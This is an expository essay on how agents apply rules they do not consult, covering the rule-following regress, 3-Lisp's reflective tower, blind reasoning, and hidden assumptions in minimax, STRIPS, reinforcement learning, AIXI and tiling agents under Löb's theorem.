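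In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a chart with words on the left and pictures on the right, which people read by running a finger straight across. Someone could add a diagram of arrows to explain how to read the chart, but a person might misread the arrows, and a second diagram explaining the arrows could be misread too. If every rule required nothing until someone interpreted it, any behavior would count as obeying it under some interpretation. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

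A mechanism that acts without consulting a rule is a good answer to Ryle's regress, which was about how anyone can begin to act. It is a much weaker answer to Wittgenstein's regress, because a broken mechanism also does something definite. The puzzle about plus and quus depends on this fact.

### Where the regress stops in a computer

A BASIC interpreter is itself a list of machine instructions, and on some computers another program, the microcode, carries out those instructions. Des Rivières (1983) gives this example in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, and asks in a note what makes the microcode run and whether the next level is fundamentally different. In a later draft, des Rivières and Smith answer that the hardware runs one of the levels, and at that point there is "no further program, and therefore no question of who runs it".

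When a processor receives the code for addition, the pattern of voltages opens certain paths through its circuits, which produce the sum. The circuits can add without looking up the rules of binary arithmetic because their designers knew those rules and arranged the transistors so that the current would conform to them. Cummins calls a chess program wired directly into a machine merely "embodied", because nothing in the machine represents it any longer.

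In 1968 Fodor answered Ryle with the example of a little man in a person's head who keeps a library. When the person wants to tie her shoes, the little man takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions. By Ryle's argument, the little man would seem to need a second little man inside him. Fodor replied that the instructions break down into simpler ones, and eventually into operations so elementary that the nervous system just performs them, as a computer performs its basic operations. Psychologists can therefore explain a skill by rules that a person represents but can't state, so long as they don't explain the elementary operations in the same way.

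This answers Ryle's general objection, but it doesn't show that anyone ties their shoes by following such instructions. In a practised adult, the whole routine might be a single elementary operation. To find out, we would need the kind of evidence Evans proposed for speakers of a language, about how a skill breaks down and how people revise it.

### Any rule, but not every rule

Every chain of consultations has to end in a rule that the agent executes without looking it up. It doesn't follow that the same rule comes at the end of every chain. Every race has a runner who finishes last, but no runner need finish last in all of them. The empty-square rule, for example, can sit at several different levels of a machine:

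| Where the empty-square rule is | What applies it | Can the game-playing program reason from it? |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the program's rulebook | A routine in the program | yes |
| An instruction in the program's text | An interpreter | no |
| Machine code | The processor | no |
| A circuit that blocks occupied squares | Nothing reads it; the circuit just works that way | no |

Logicians can also choose how much of a logic to state as axioms and how much to execute as rules. Systems in the style of David Hilbert state most of their logic as axioms and execute little besides *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Gerhard Gentzen's natural deduction states almost no axioms and executes a dozen or so rules. Both can prove the same theorems. But a logician can't reduce the number of rules to zero, because a system with axioms and no rules proves only its axioms.

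The regress does not prevent an agent from representing a rule that it also executes. The rulebook program could store a correct account of its own rule-applying routine and draw conclusions from it, but it would still apply its rules by running the routine.

### A language that describes its own interpreter

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith pursued this possibility about as far as it can go. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), he designed 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as the data they work on, so it is easy to write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp, and programmers had been doing so for years. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith complains that such an interpreter has no connection with the process it describes. He compares it to a drunk who lectures on the evils of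 drink without realising that the lecture applies to him.

Smith wanted an agent's description of its behavior to be connected to that behavior in both directions. He gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, and her conclusions must be able to change how she paddles next.

In 3-Lisp a programmer can label a procedure as *reflective*. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the procedure runs one level up, as part of the interpreter. It receives the expressions in the call before the interpreter has evaluated them. It also receives the *environment*, a record of which names have which values, and the *continuation*, which represents everything the interpreter was going to do with the result. One of Smith's examples, BOUND, checks the environment to see whether a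 name has a value. Another, QUIT, discards the continuation, so the rest of the computation never happens. Programmers can even define "if" as a reflective procedure.

The interpreter is a 3-Lisp program, so a second copy of it runs the first, a third copy runs the second, and so on without end. Smith deliberately built the philosophers' regress. Des Rivières (1984) shows in the next version of his paper that the levels have real effects. When a user calls QUIT at level 1, the interpreter there stops, and the next prompt comes from level 2.

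A finite machine can run this tower because nearly all the levels are doing the same thing. Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if it processes nothing but the interpreter's own code. A program's *degree of introspection*, D, is the smallest number *m* such that every level above *m* is boring. Ordinary programs have D = 1, and a program that runs some of its own code one level up has D = 2. Suppose G is a conventional, non-reflective program that can run anything with D = 1. An interpreter that is running a program of degree *n* has only degree *n* − 1 itself. So if a programmer puts one copy of the interpreter between G and the user's program, G can handle D = 2. In general,

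copies of the interpreter needed = D − 1.

Because D isn't known in advance, G could start with no copies and restart the whole computation with one more each time it reaches something it can't handle. The efficient version instead works out what state an extra interpreter would have been in if it had been running from the beginning, and continues from that state one level higher. Each extra layer slows the program enormously, so G also moves back down when the computation becomes routine again, provided that the user's code hasn't left anything at the higher level that will matter later. A program that kept needing new levels would never finish, just as a program that keeps calling itself never finishes. Smith says the finite implementation is about 50 lines long.

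G produces the behavior of the whole tower without being one of its levels. According to the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982), the interpreter that programs can inspect doesn't show how 3-Lisp is finite. The manual includes a separate 3-Lisp program that describes a finite implementation. But like Lisp's older self-descriptions, this program only describes the language, so editing it would not alter G. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) objected more generally that describing the tower in a reflective language presupposes the understanding the description is meant to provide, and they wrote a description that doesn't use reflection.

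Addition is a small example of the problem. When an interpreter reaches "2 + 3", its code adds the two numbers. The interpreter above has to carry out that addition, and its code does the same thing. Des Rivières remarks that for an instant every level in the tower is waiting to pass along the answer. In practice G gets the answer from the hardware. The interpreter's account of addition is correct, but following it requires already being able to add.

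Designers can choose how much a self-description covers. 3-Lisp's omits error handling, data storage, and input and output, though des Rivières notes that another dialect could include these. Smith adds that it "completely absorbs the animating agency of the whole computation", meaning that it doesn't describe what makes the computation run. A richer dialect could describe that too, but something would still have to run the description.

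The description exists while the program runs, and the program can use it, so it meets two of the conditions for explicit representation. It probably does not meet the remaining condition, that evidence could lead the agent to revise it. If a program changes the description, the interpreter changes to match, so evidence cannot reveal a mismatch between them. Smith says that expressions in such a language serve mainly to produce behavior and only secondarily to make claims. That makes the description more like FIXIT's directive to check the plug than like a belief about plugs.

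3-Lisp depended on a theory of meaning that was in neither the interpreter nor G. Smith had a working version of 3-Lisp within a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year putting the theory into words. He estimates that this took ten times as much work as building the system. He thought that to make a system that could reflect on everything about itself, someone would have to put that theory into the system too.

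### Reasoning blindly

Hardware explains how an agent can act on a rule it doesn't consult. For a calculator there may be nothing more to explain. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) is willing to say that a calculator follows the rule for addition, because its programming explains its answers, but he points out that it doesn't give those answers for reasons. People do act for reasons, and he thinks the regress returns for them. Someone might adopt a rule by forming a general intention, such as to answer every email immediately. To act on that intention, she has to work out that it applies to the email in front of her, and working that out itself requires following a rule. Boghossian concludes that the most basic rule-following can't consist in having an intention, or any other state with the rule as its content. Yet Kripke's arguments suggest that it can't consist in a mere disposition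 either.

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, replies that even a blind disposition to follow a rule involves more than mere causation. Wright (2012) takes up the suggestion that the basic steps are *sub-personal*, meaning that they happen in a person's brain without being anything she does. Boghossian doesn't think this helps, because he is asking about conscious, voluntary reasoning. For an agent like CHESS, the sub-personal answer seems good enough, because it stops the regress of acts and CHESS plays the same whether or not we call what remains "reasoning".

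A rule that an agent follows blindly may also be a bad one. A gambler might always bet on black after a run of reds, and his rule would make sense of his bets without justifying them. In the first half of *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2003), Boghossian asks what justifies a thinker in relying on a good rule that she can't defend. His example is a concertgoer who learns that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. She sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes by modus ponens that Argerich is playing today.

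An inference can be valid without the thinker being justified in making it. Someone who knew only that *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* were positive whole numbers, with *n* greater than 2, could not justifiably infer from this alone that *x*<sup>*n*</sup> + *y*<sup>*n*</sup> is not equal to *z*<sup>*n*</sup>. That inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but it is Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. Requiring the inference to be "simple" as well as valid doesn't solve the problem. As Boghossian says, "simple" can only mean that the thinker easily sees that the inference is valid, and then her seeing this is what justifies the inference.

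Perhaps the concertgoer must be able to know, by reflection alone, that her premises support her conclusion. Suppose she has somehow seen that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to her own inference, she has to reason that if an inference has that form it is valid, that hers has that form, and that hers is therefore valid. This reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so she is entitled to it only if she was already entitled to use modus ponens. Boghossian argues that seeing the validity of each inference separately doesn't help, because she would still have to infer that she may draw this conclusion. He quotes a reply by Wright on behalf of the other side, that seeing that a conclusion follows might entitle her to accept it directly, without a further premise. In Carroll's terms, Achilles should have refused to write C down. This avoids the circle, but Boghossian complains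 that nobody has explained clearly what this kind of seeing could be.

He himself thinks that basic reasoning can be "blind but blameless". He suggests that being ready to reason by modus ponens is part of having the concept *if*. A thinker who waited until she had justified the rule couldn't even have thoughts about what follows if today is the 20th, so nobody can blame her for using it without a justification. In the paper's other half, Williamson challenges this account of what it takes to have a concept. The logician Vann McGee is a difficult case for it, because he obviously understands the word "if" but argued in 1985 that modus ponens fails for certain complicated conditionals. The account also has to exclude concepts that come with bad rules, such as the connective "tonk", which Arthur Prior invented. Its rules let a person infer "P tonk Q" from P, and then Q from "P tonk Q", so anything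 follows from anything.

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, consider the idea that using a basic rule needs no further justification, since justification has to end somewhere and a basic rule is a plausible place. This can't be a complete answer, because the gambler's rule might be basic for him. In later work they proposed that a thinker is justified in using a basic rule if she needs it for a project that reason requires of her, such as explaining what she observes. This would exclude the gambler's rule, but it makes the justification depend on which projects reason requires.

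None of these views requires the thinker to endorse modus ponens before she uses it. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, replies that being justified in making an inference is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that it is valid. If every inference had to meet this condition, the regress would start again. It is more reasonable to expect a reflective thinker to be able to give such a justification eventually, and Boghossian allows for this. He thinks people can come to know that modus ponens is valid through an argument that uses modus ponens, although that argument can't be what first justified them in using the rule. Löb's theorem puts a stricter limit on using a formal system to justify its own proofs in this way.

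## What planners and game-search programs assume without stating

Every agent executes some rules that it does not consult, but the regress argument does not identify which ones. Game-search programs and planners are good places to look for them because their central algorithms are short. An assumption about the opponent can be built into a single arithmetic operation, and an assumption about the world into a step that leaves most of a list unchanged.

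### Two assumptions in minimax

Classical chess programs choose moves using some version of *minimax*. The program builds a tree of possible continuations and scores the positions at the ends of the branches, with higher scores better for itself. It then works back to the current position, assigning each earlier position the lowest score among the positions one move later if the opponent is to move, and the highest if the program is to move.

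Suppose the program can play A or B. After A, the opponent can move to a position worth 3 or 4; after B, to one worth 2 or 10.

| Move | Scores after the reply | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 or 10 | 2 | 6 |

Two game-search programs can have the same rules, scoring and search tree but choose different moves because they make different assumptions about the opponent, even though neither program states its assumption explicitly. A minimax program rates each move by the lowest score among the opponent's possible replies, which assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. A program that uses the average score instead assumes the opponent will reply at random.

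If the opponent finds the stronger reply with probability *q*, A is worth 4 − *q* on average and B is worth 10 − 8*q*, so B is better whenever *q* is below 6/7, or about 86%. Whether minimax relies on a strong opponent depends on the program's goal. Move A guarantees at least 3 against an opponent of any skill. But if the goal is the highest average score, A is the better choice only when the opponent finds the stronger reply more than 6/7 of the time.

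Taking the minimum also affects which replies the program examines. To save time, most chess programs stop examining a move once it has been shown that it can't beat the best one so far. With A already worth 3, a program that finds the reply worth 2 drops B immediately, without evaluating the reply worth 10, so it has no record that B could have led to that outcome.

Taking the maximum on the program's own future turns relies on the assumption that the program will play the best move when it gets there. Suppose move C leads to a position that is worth 10 if the program then finds the right follow-up and 0 if it doesn't, while move D is certain to be worth 6. The maximum step gives C a value of 10. If the program has a 50% chance of finding the follow-up, C is worth only 5, and it beats D only if that chance is above 60%. The program might fail to play a follow-up it has already found because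 it had three minutes for this decision and will have two seconds for the next, or because a human partner will take over the game.

Assuming that the program will choose the maximum-value move on its own later turns is more dangerous than assuming that its opponent will choose the minimum-value move. The program does worse than predicted if its own later play is weaker than assumed, whereas a weaker opponent lets it do better than predicted.

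A programmer could have the program store an estimate of *q*, use it in place of the minimum, and revise it after every game. The program would then represent how strong its opponent is, and could switch from A to B against a weak one. It would still have background assumptions, for instance that the opponent is equally likely to make a mistake in every kind of position.

### Where STRIPS keeps "nothing else changes"

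A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to navigate and push boxes around. STRIPS describes a situation by a set of logical sentences. It describes each action by a precondition, a *delete list* of sentences that may no longer be true after the action, and an *add list* of sentences that the action makes true. To predict what an action will do, it computes

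new description = (old description − delete list) + add list

A delivery robot might have these actions:

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel | Robot in mailroom, parcel in mailroom | Parcel in mailroom | Robot holds parcel |
| Go to office | Robot in mailroom, door open | Robot in mailroom | Robot in office |
| Put down parcel | Robot in office, robot holds parcel | Robot holds parcel | Parcel in office |

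At the start, the robot and the parcel are in the mailroom and the door is open. The goal is for the parcel to be in the office. The three actions in order form a valid plan because each action's preconditions are in the description when the robot performs it, and the goal is in the description at the end. The sentence "door open" stays in the description throughout because no delete list contains it.

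The robot has no sentence stating that picking up a parcel leaves doors as they were. Nilsson and Fikes explain in their paper that they named only the relations an action affects and chose "to assume that the unnamed relations remain valid". The planner applies this assumption at every update, but no sentence in the planner states it. A special "extra-logical mechanism" computes the new description, and the planner uses logic only to answer questions within a single description.

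Suppose a cleaner shuts the door while the robot is picking up the parcel. If the robot has no sensor, it drives into the door, deletes "robot in mailroom", adds "robot in office" and lowers the parcel onto the mailroom floor. Its final description contains "parcel in office", even though the planner made no mistake. A robot with a camera could replace "door open" with "door shut" and make a new plan, but that corrects only a fact about that door today. The robot still has nowhere to record that other people shut doors, so it will make the original plan again tomorrow.

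In *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, McCarthy (1985) wrote the whole update as one axiom. If an action's precondition is met, a sentence is in the database after the action exactly when the action adds it, or when it was there before and the action doesn't delete it. This axiom concerns only the database, so it remains true when the cleaner shuts the door. Under a second axiom, whatever is in the database is true in the world. McCarthy introduced it to let preconditions refer to more complicated statements, but it also fairly summarizes what the delivery robot relies on, and it becomes false when the cleaner shuts the door.

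McCarthy also remarks that if much of the knowledge is in the updating rules, the sentences may contain very little. He passes on a warning from the logician Vladimir Lifschitz that adding a true sentence to a STRIPS system can damage it. Suppose an engineer adds the true sentence "robot and parcel are in the same room", and the robot then leaves the mailroom for the office without the parcel. The action deletes "robot in mailroom" but leaves the engineer's sentence, which is now false. To prevent this, Nilsson and Fikes had required every derived sentence to carry a record of the basic sentences it depends on, so that the planner could check whether those were still there. The planner therefore also relies on whoever adds a derived sentence to add this record.

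### Writing the assumption down

The *situation calculus* is a notation for reasoning about actions by ordinary logic. It writes *result(a, s)* for the situation that follows when the agent does action *a* in situation *s*. Cordell Green had built a planner of this kind before STRIPS. Such a planner can use only what it can prove, so it needs a *frame axiom* for each thing that an action leaves unchanged, such as:

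If the door is open in *s*, it is open in *result(pick up parcel, s)*.

With 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, the other 180 pairs each need a frame axiom, which states that the action leaves the fact unchanged.

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* gives the example of an axiom that a blue thing is still blue after someone moves it. The planner needs a similar axiom for picking up a blue thing, for giving it away and for every other action. A single axiom that blue things stay blue would be shorter, but false for any robot that can paint. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this difficulty the *frame problem*. Dennett and others have since applied the name to the much broader question of how an agent finds the relevant part of what it knows in time to use it.

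Raymond Reiter's *successor-state axioms* are more compact. There is one for each fact, and it lists every action that could change that fact. For the door it would be:

The door is open after an action if and only if the action was opening the door, or the door was already open and the action was not shutting it.

Twenty facts then need 20 such axioms. They have nearly the same form as McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS, but they are about doors and parcels, and the planner can use them as premises. According to Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999), these axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem. The planner still has to infer what hasn't changed. Carrying 20 facts through a plan of 10 steps can take 200 inferences, nearly all of them to establish that something stayed the same. STRIPS instead leaves the unchanged sentences in place. Nilsson and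 Fikes expected their convention to cut the search effort drastically.

Even with the successor-state axiom, the robot fails to get the parcel through the door. It proves that the door will be open because no action in the plan shuts it, but the door is shut. The camera image now contradicts something the robot has proved from premises it holds, though, so at least one of those premises must be false. A robot that can revise its axioms could attribute the error to the one about the door.

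Brachman and Levesque (2005) list several limitations of this version of the situation calculus, including that it allows "no hidden exogenous actions", meaning actions by someone else that the agent doesn't know about. This assumption is built into the notation rather than stated as an axiom. The expression *result(a, s)* has a place for one action and no place for what someone else, such as a cleaner, is doing at the same time. The frame axioms made explicit an assumption that had been implicit in the update, but they left this one implicit. A designer could make it explicit too, by adding the action "someone shuts the door" and allowing it to occur between any two of the robot's own actions. A valid plan would then have to include checking the door. It would also depend on the designer's list of other people's actions being complete.

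An agent's own actions can also cause unlisted changes. Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room as planned, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had the information that the bomb was there, but nothing linked moving the wagon to moving the bomb. Dennett sees the same weakness in the STRIPS convention, because an action almost always does more than its description lists.

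### Deciding in advance

A robot that looks at the door just before going through it doesn't need to assume that the door has stayed open. In the 1980s several researchers built agents around this idea. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued that people continually decide what to do now, "before and beneath" any planning. They wrote a program that uses no explicit models of the world. It plays Pengo, an arcade game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*).

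Pengi has no plan. Its designers worked out in advance what the penguin should do in various circumstances and built the results into something like an electronic circuit that goes directly from what is on the screen to a move. The circuit responds to things according to their role in the action, such as being the bee that is chasing the penguin. It has no names for individual bees, so the same circuitry works for every bee.

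Pengi executes rules about kicking blocks without representing those rules, and if a new level had blocks that crumbled when kicked, it would keep kicking them. But it doesn't rely on the bees still being where they were a moment ago. The STRIPS robot does rely on things staying put, because it uses stored sentences to predict several steps ahead. An agent that represents less can therefore make fewer background assumptions, as long as whatever matters is in view when it acts. Compiled rules do badly when something that matters is out of view. A delivery robot with the rule "if the door is shut, wait" would cope with the cleaner, but if the door was shut on a Friday evening, the robot might wait until Monday.

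Such a design could also be too large. A table with an entry for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>20</sup> entries, just over a million, and each further fact doubles that number. Matthew Ginsberg criticized *universal plans*, which specify a response to every possible situation, and extended the criticism to Pengi. Chapman defended Pengi in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, arguing that plans are neither necessary for activity nor always useful in it. Pengi isn't a table of that kind, since one piece of its circuitry covers many situations, but a human had to work out how to make the circuitry that compact, and did so for only one game.

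Simple agents also get help from their surroundings. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) argue that studying an agent's environment should include the conventions and regularities that agents themselves maintain, and they examine how these simplify an agent's computation. If the office staff prop the door open during working hours, the robot needs no rule about doors. If the robot always returns to its charger after a delivery, it never has to search for the charger. The robot need not represent either regularity. Its routine works only while everyone keeps to these habits, just as Cummins's directions worked only while a neighbour's station wagon stayed where it was.

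Experiments can partly answer whether deliberation is worthwhile. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a world that changes unpredictably while the robot is thinking. The robot must push tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. Experimenters can separately adjust the world and how the robot decides what is worth thinking about. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right way to reason depends largely on the environment. They found the idea of compiling all decisions in advance interesting, but left open whether anyone could do so in complex domains.

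To see why the environment matters, suppose a quick robot heads for the nearest hole, worth 6 points, while a deliberate robot first thinks for 20 seconds and finds a hole worth 10. Each robot then needs 10 seconds to push a tile into its hole.

| Chance per second that a hole disappears | Quick robot's expected points | Deliberate robot's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.1 |

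The two do equally well at about 2.5%. These figures cover a single hole, so they leave out the extra time the quick robot has for other holes. A robot that always thinks for 20 seconds relies on the world changing slowly but does not represent how fast the world changes. A robot that counted the holes it lost could think for less time when it began losing them faster.

### The line between the agent and the world

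All these programs have a boundary between themselves and what they act on. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, has the boundary in its purest form. As Demski and Garrabrant present it, AIXI considers every computer program *q* that might be its environment. Such a program takes in the agent's actions *a* and gives back observations *o* and rewards *r*. AIXI keeps the programs that fit its experience so far, those for which

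*U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub> … *a*<sub>*m*</sub>) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> … *o*<sub>*m*</sub>*r*<sub>*m*</sub>

holds for the steps already past, where *U* is a computer that runs *q*, and *m* is the last step that counts. Each program has the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI then works back through the possible futures much as a chess program does. It takes the maximum over its own actions, but over the environment's responses it takes a weighted sum instead of a minimum. No real computer can carry out the whole calculation.

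The environment receives only AIXI's actions, and the formula has no term for the machine that computes it. Suppose a robot running on AIXI considered sawing through its own power cable. It might expect no reward afterwards, if it had evidence of what happens to robots without power. But the formula still takes a maximum at every later step, which assumes that the robot will still be able to choose, just as the maximum for move C assumed that the program would play competently later.

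Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "dualistic" when it is separate from its environment, like Alexei, who plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller. A chess program is nearly in this position, since no move on the board can alter its code. A robot is not, because it is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings and has no fixed list of the ways they can affect it. AIXI could not learn from experience that it was part of its environment, because evidence only shifts weight among environment programs, and each of those programs models an environment separate from the agent. The programs are also all computable, whereas a world that contained AIXI would not be.

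### The Markov assumption

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, contains the *Markov assumption*. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, define this as the supposition that there is a bundle of information, the *state*, which is sufficient for predicting the next reward and the next state. Nothing about how the agent got there would improve the prediction. Many learning methods rest on the Bellman equation, which gives the value *V* of a state *s*:

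*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action *a*, plus the average value of the states *s′* that may follow, multiplied by a factor γ to discount for the delay. The right-hand side of the equation includes only the current state and the action, so the notation, like *result(a, s)*, builds in the assumption that nothing earlier affects what happens next.

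Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip every morning and one every afternoon, and its state records only which room it is in. The door is unlocked in the mornings and locked in the afternoons, so a trip through it is worth 10 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon. A trip by the stairs is always worth 6. After enough trips, the robot estimates that the door is worth 5 and always takes the stairs, averaging 6 per trip. If its state also recorded the time of day, it would use the door in the mornings and the stairs in the afternoons, averaging 8.

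The robot's failures at the door are perfectly regular, but a robot with this state cannot distinguish them from random ones. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) makes the general point that the Bellman equation treats such departures from the Markov assumption as noise. The standard remedy is to assume that a complete Markov state exists and that the agent sees only part of it. The agent's full observation history always qualifies as such a state, but it soon becomes too long to use.

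Harutyunyan and colleagues think this remedy is incomplete because it still places the perfect state "out there", independent of the agent. They are interested in actions that make the agent's surroundings better for thinking and working, such as tidying a desk or writing in a notebook. The delivery robot, for example, might chalk "locked after noon" on the door. It gets no reward when it makes the mark, and the benefit comes on later trips that its state may not distinguish from others, so ordinary learning will rarely discover that benefit. They conclude that reward maximisation alone is not sufficient for intelligent behavior in such worlds, and that agents also need a drive towards "coherence", a good fit between agent and environment. They sketch a mathematics of coherence based on complex numbers.

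Their diagnosis is more convincing than their conclusion. They accept that tidying and note-taking may, and should, eventually lead to more reward. They show that present methods have trouble learning such actions, which is a reason to improve the methods or the state, but not yet a reason to add a second principle. They have yet to develop the proposal technically.

Abel and colleagues had complained two years earlier that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They count this emphasis on environments as one of three implicit assumptions, or "dogmas". Another is that learning ends when the agent has found a solution. A delivery robot built on that assumption would stop learning once its route worked, and would have trouble when the office changed the locks. The last is that reward can express any goal. According to work they cite, a Markov reward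 function can capture someone's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who writes a reward function relies on these axioms, but the agent that learns from it has no access to them.

### What the agent loses and what it gains

Dennett suggests that a good robot should be capable of surprise, for example when the mayonnaise for its sandwich turns out to be concrete. He points out that only an agent that expected something else can be surprised. The delivery robot with a camera can be surprised in this sense, because it holds the sentence "door open" and notices that this prediction has failed when it sees a shut door. The learning robot can't notice such a failure, because it correctly expects the door to be locked half the time. A minimax program playing a weak opponent can't either,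 unless it records the replies it predicted and compares them with the ones it gets.

A robot can notice a failed prediction without being able to question the assumption behind it. If it represented "nobody else moves this door", it could give that claim a probability and take the stairs on days when the cleaner is around, before a plan failed. After a failure, it could also tell an engineer which assumption was false. The STRIPS robot with a camera can report only that the door is shut, and the one without a camera wrongly reports that it has delivered the parcel.

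Yet stating more takes more computation. In Dennett's story, the designers replace R1 with a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next model sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb explodes while it is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

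A designer also couldn't list every assumption. Dennett quotes McCarthy on the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a two-person boat. A listener asks why they can't use a bridge. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. People rely on an unspoken "other things being equal", which is useful because nobody has to specify the other things.

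As a compromise, the delivery robot can check only the next action's preconditions against its sensor readings before acting. The whole plan then takes only six checks, two for each action. The robot would find the door shut before driving into it, but it still couldn't represent the possibility that someone might shut the door again.

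## Whether an agent must endorse the reasoning it acts on

A delivery robot can use its planner without ever judging it. It carries out the actions the planner produces, and if the planner relies on a false assumption, the robot drives into a door. But a robot that can also build a second robot or rewrite its own planner has to predict what the new planner will achieve. If the new planner works like the old one, that prediction requires the robot to judge the reasoning it already uses.

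*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem in a simplified agent that reasons by formal proof. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor.

Proof is attractive here because weaker assurances leave a risk of error that accumulates with each rewrite. If an agent rewrites itself 1,000 times and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goal, the chance that the goal survives them all is about 37%.

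### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent, A, has a goal G, such as "the parcel is in the office by noon". It also has a proof system T, consisting of axioms and rules of inference. T includes ordinary arithmetic, and because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, T can express claims about those too. A follows one rule:

*Do b only if T proves "if I do b, then G".*

A executes this rule without needing any statement that T's proofs are reliable. If it finds a proof that carrying the parcel upstairs will achieve G, it carries the parcel upstairs.

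Suppose A is considering whether to build B and leave the parcel to it. B has the same goal and the same proof system, and follows the same rule. A may build B only if T proves "if I build B, then G". The natural proof goes like this:

1. B's program lets it do an action only after it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G.
2. So if B does some action *b*, T proves "if B does *b*, then G".
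3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if B does *b*, then G.

A also has to show that B will act rather than search for a proof forever, but suppose it has done that. The difficulty is the third step, that T is sound.

A could avoid that step by working out exactly what B will do and checking that it succeeds, but then A would have done all of B's thinking and could have delivered the parcel itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a builder that can't predict its successor's actions. Such a builder has to reason from the successor's general properties instead.

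Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ". In this notation, A needs T to prove

□φ → φ

where φ is "if B does *b*, then G", for every action *b* that B might choose.

### Why Löb's theorem blocks the proof

The formula □φ → φ looks harmless. It only states that φ is true if T proves it, and anyone who uses T seems committed to that already. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove it only in cases where it is no use:

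*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. By a standard technique, a logician can construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves ψ.
2. Then T also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is equivalent to ψ.
3. T also proves that it proves ψ, because T can check any proof that exists.
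4. Putting these together, T proves φ.
5. By the formula □φ → φ, φ is true.

This reasoning establishes "if T proves ψ, then φ". This statement is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. T can also prove that T proves ψ, and φ follows.

If φ is "0 = 1", the formula □φ → φ means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this formula, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

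The theorem means that A can get the third step for an action from T only if T already proves that the action achieves G. Suppose B will choose among 50 routes for the parcel. Only three reach the office in time, and finding them takes a long calculation. A can't prove that the other 47 would get the parcel there in time, because that is false. A also can't prove that B will avoid those 47 without running B's whole calculation itself. Without that calculation, A would need to prove that T never proves a certain false claim about those routes, and any proof that T fails to prove something is also a proof that T is consistent.

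A will therefore act on any suitable proof it finds in T, but it can't approve of building another agent that does the same. It also can't approve of its own future reasoning, since tomorrow's A is a successor whose proofs today's A hasn't seen. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true, and calls the inability to form this trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

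### What the agent can still accept

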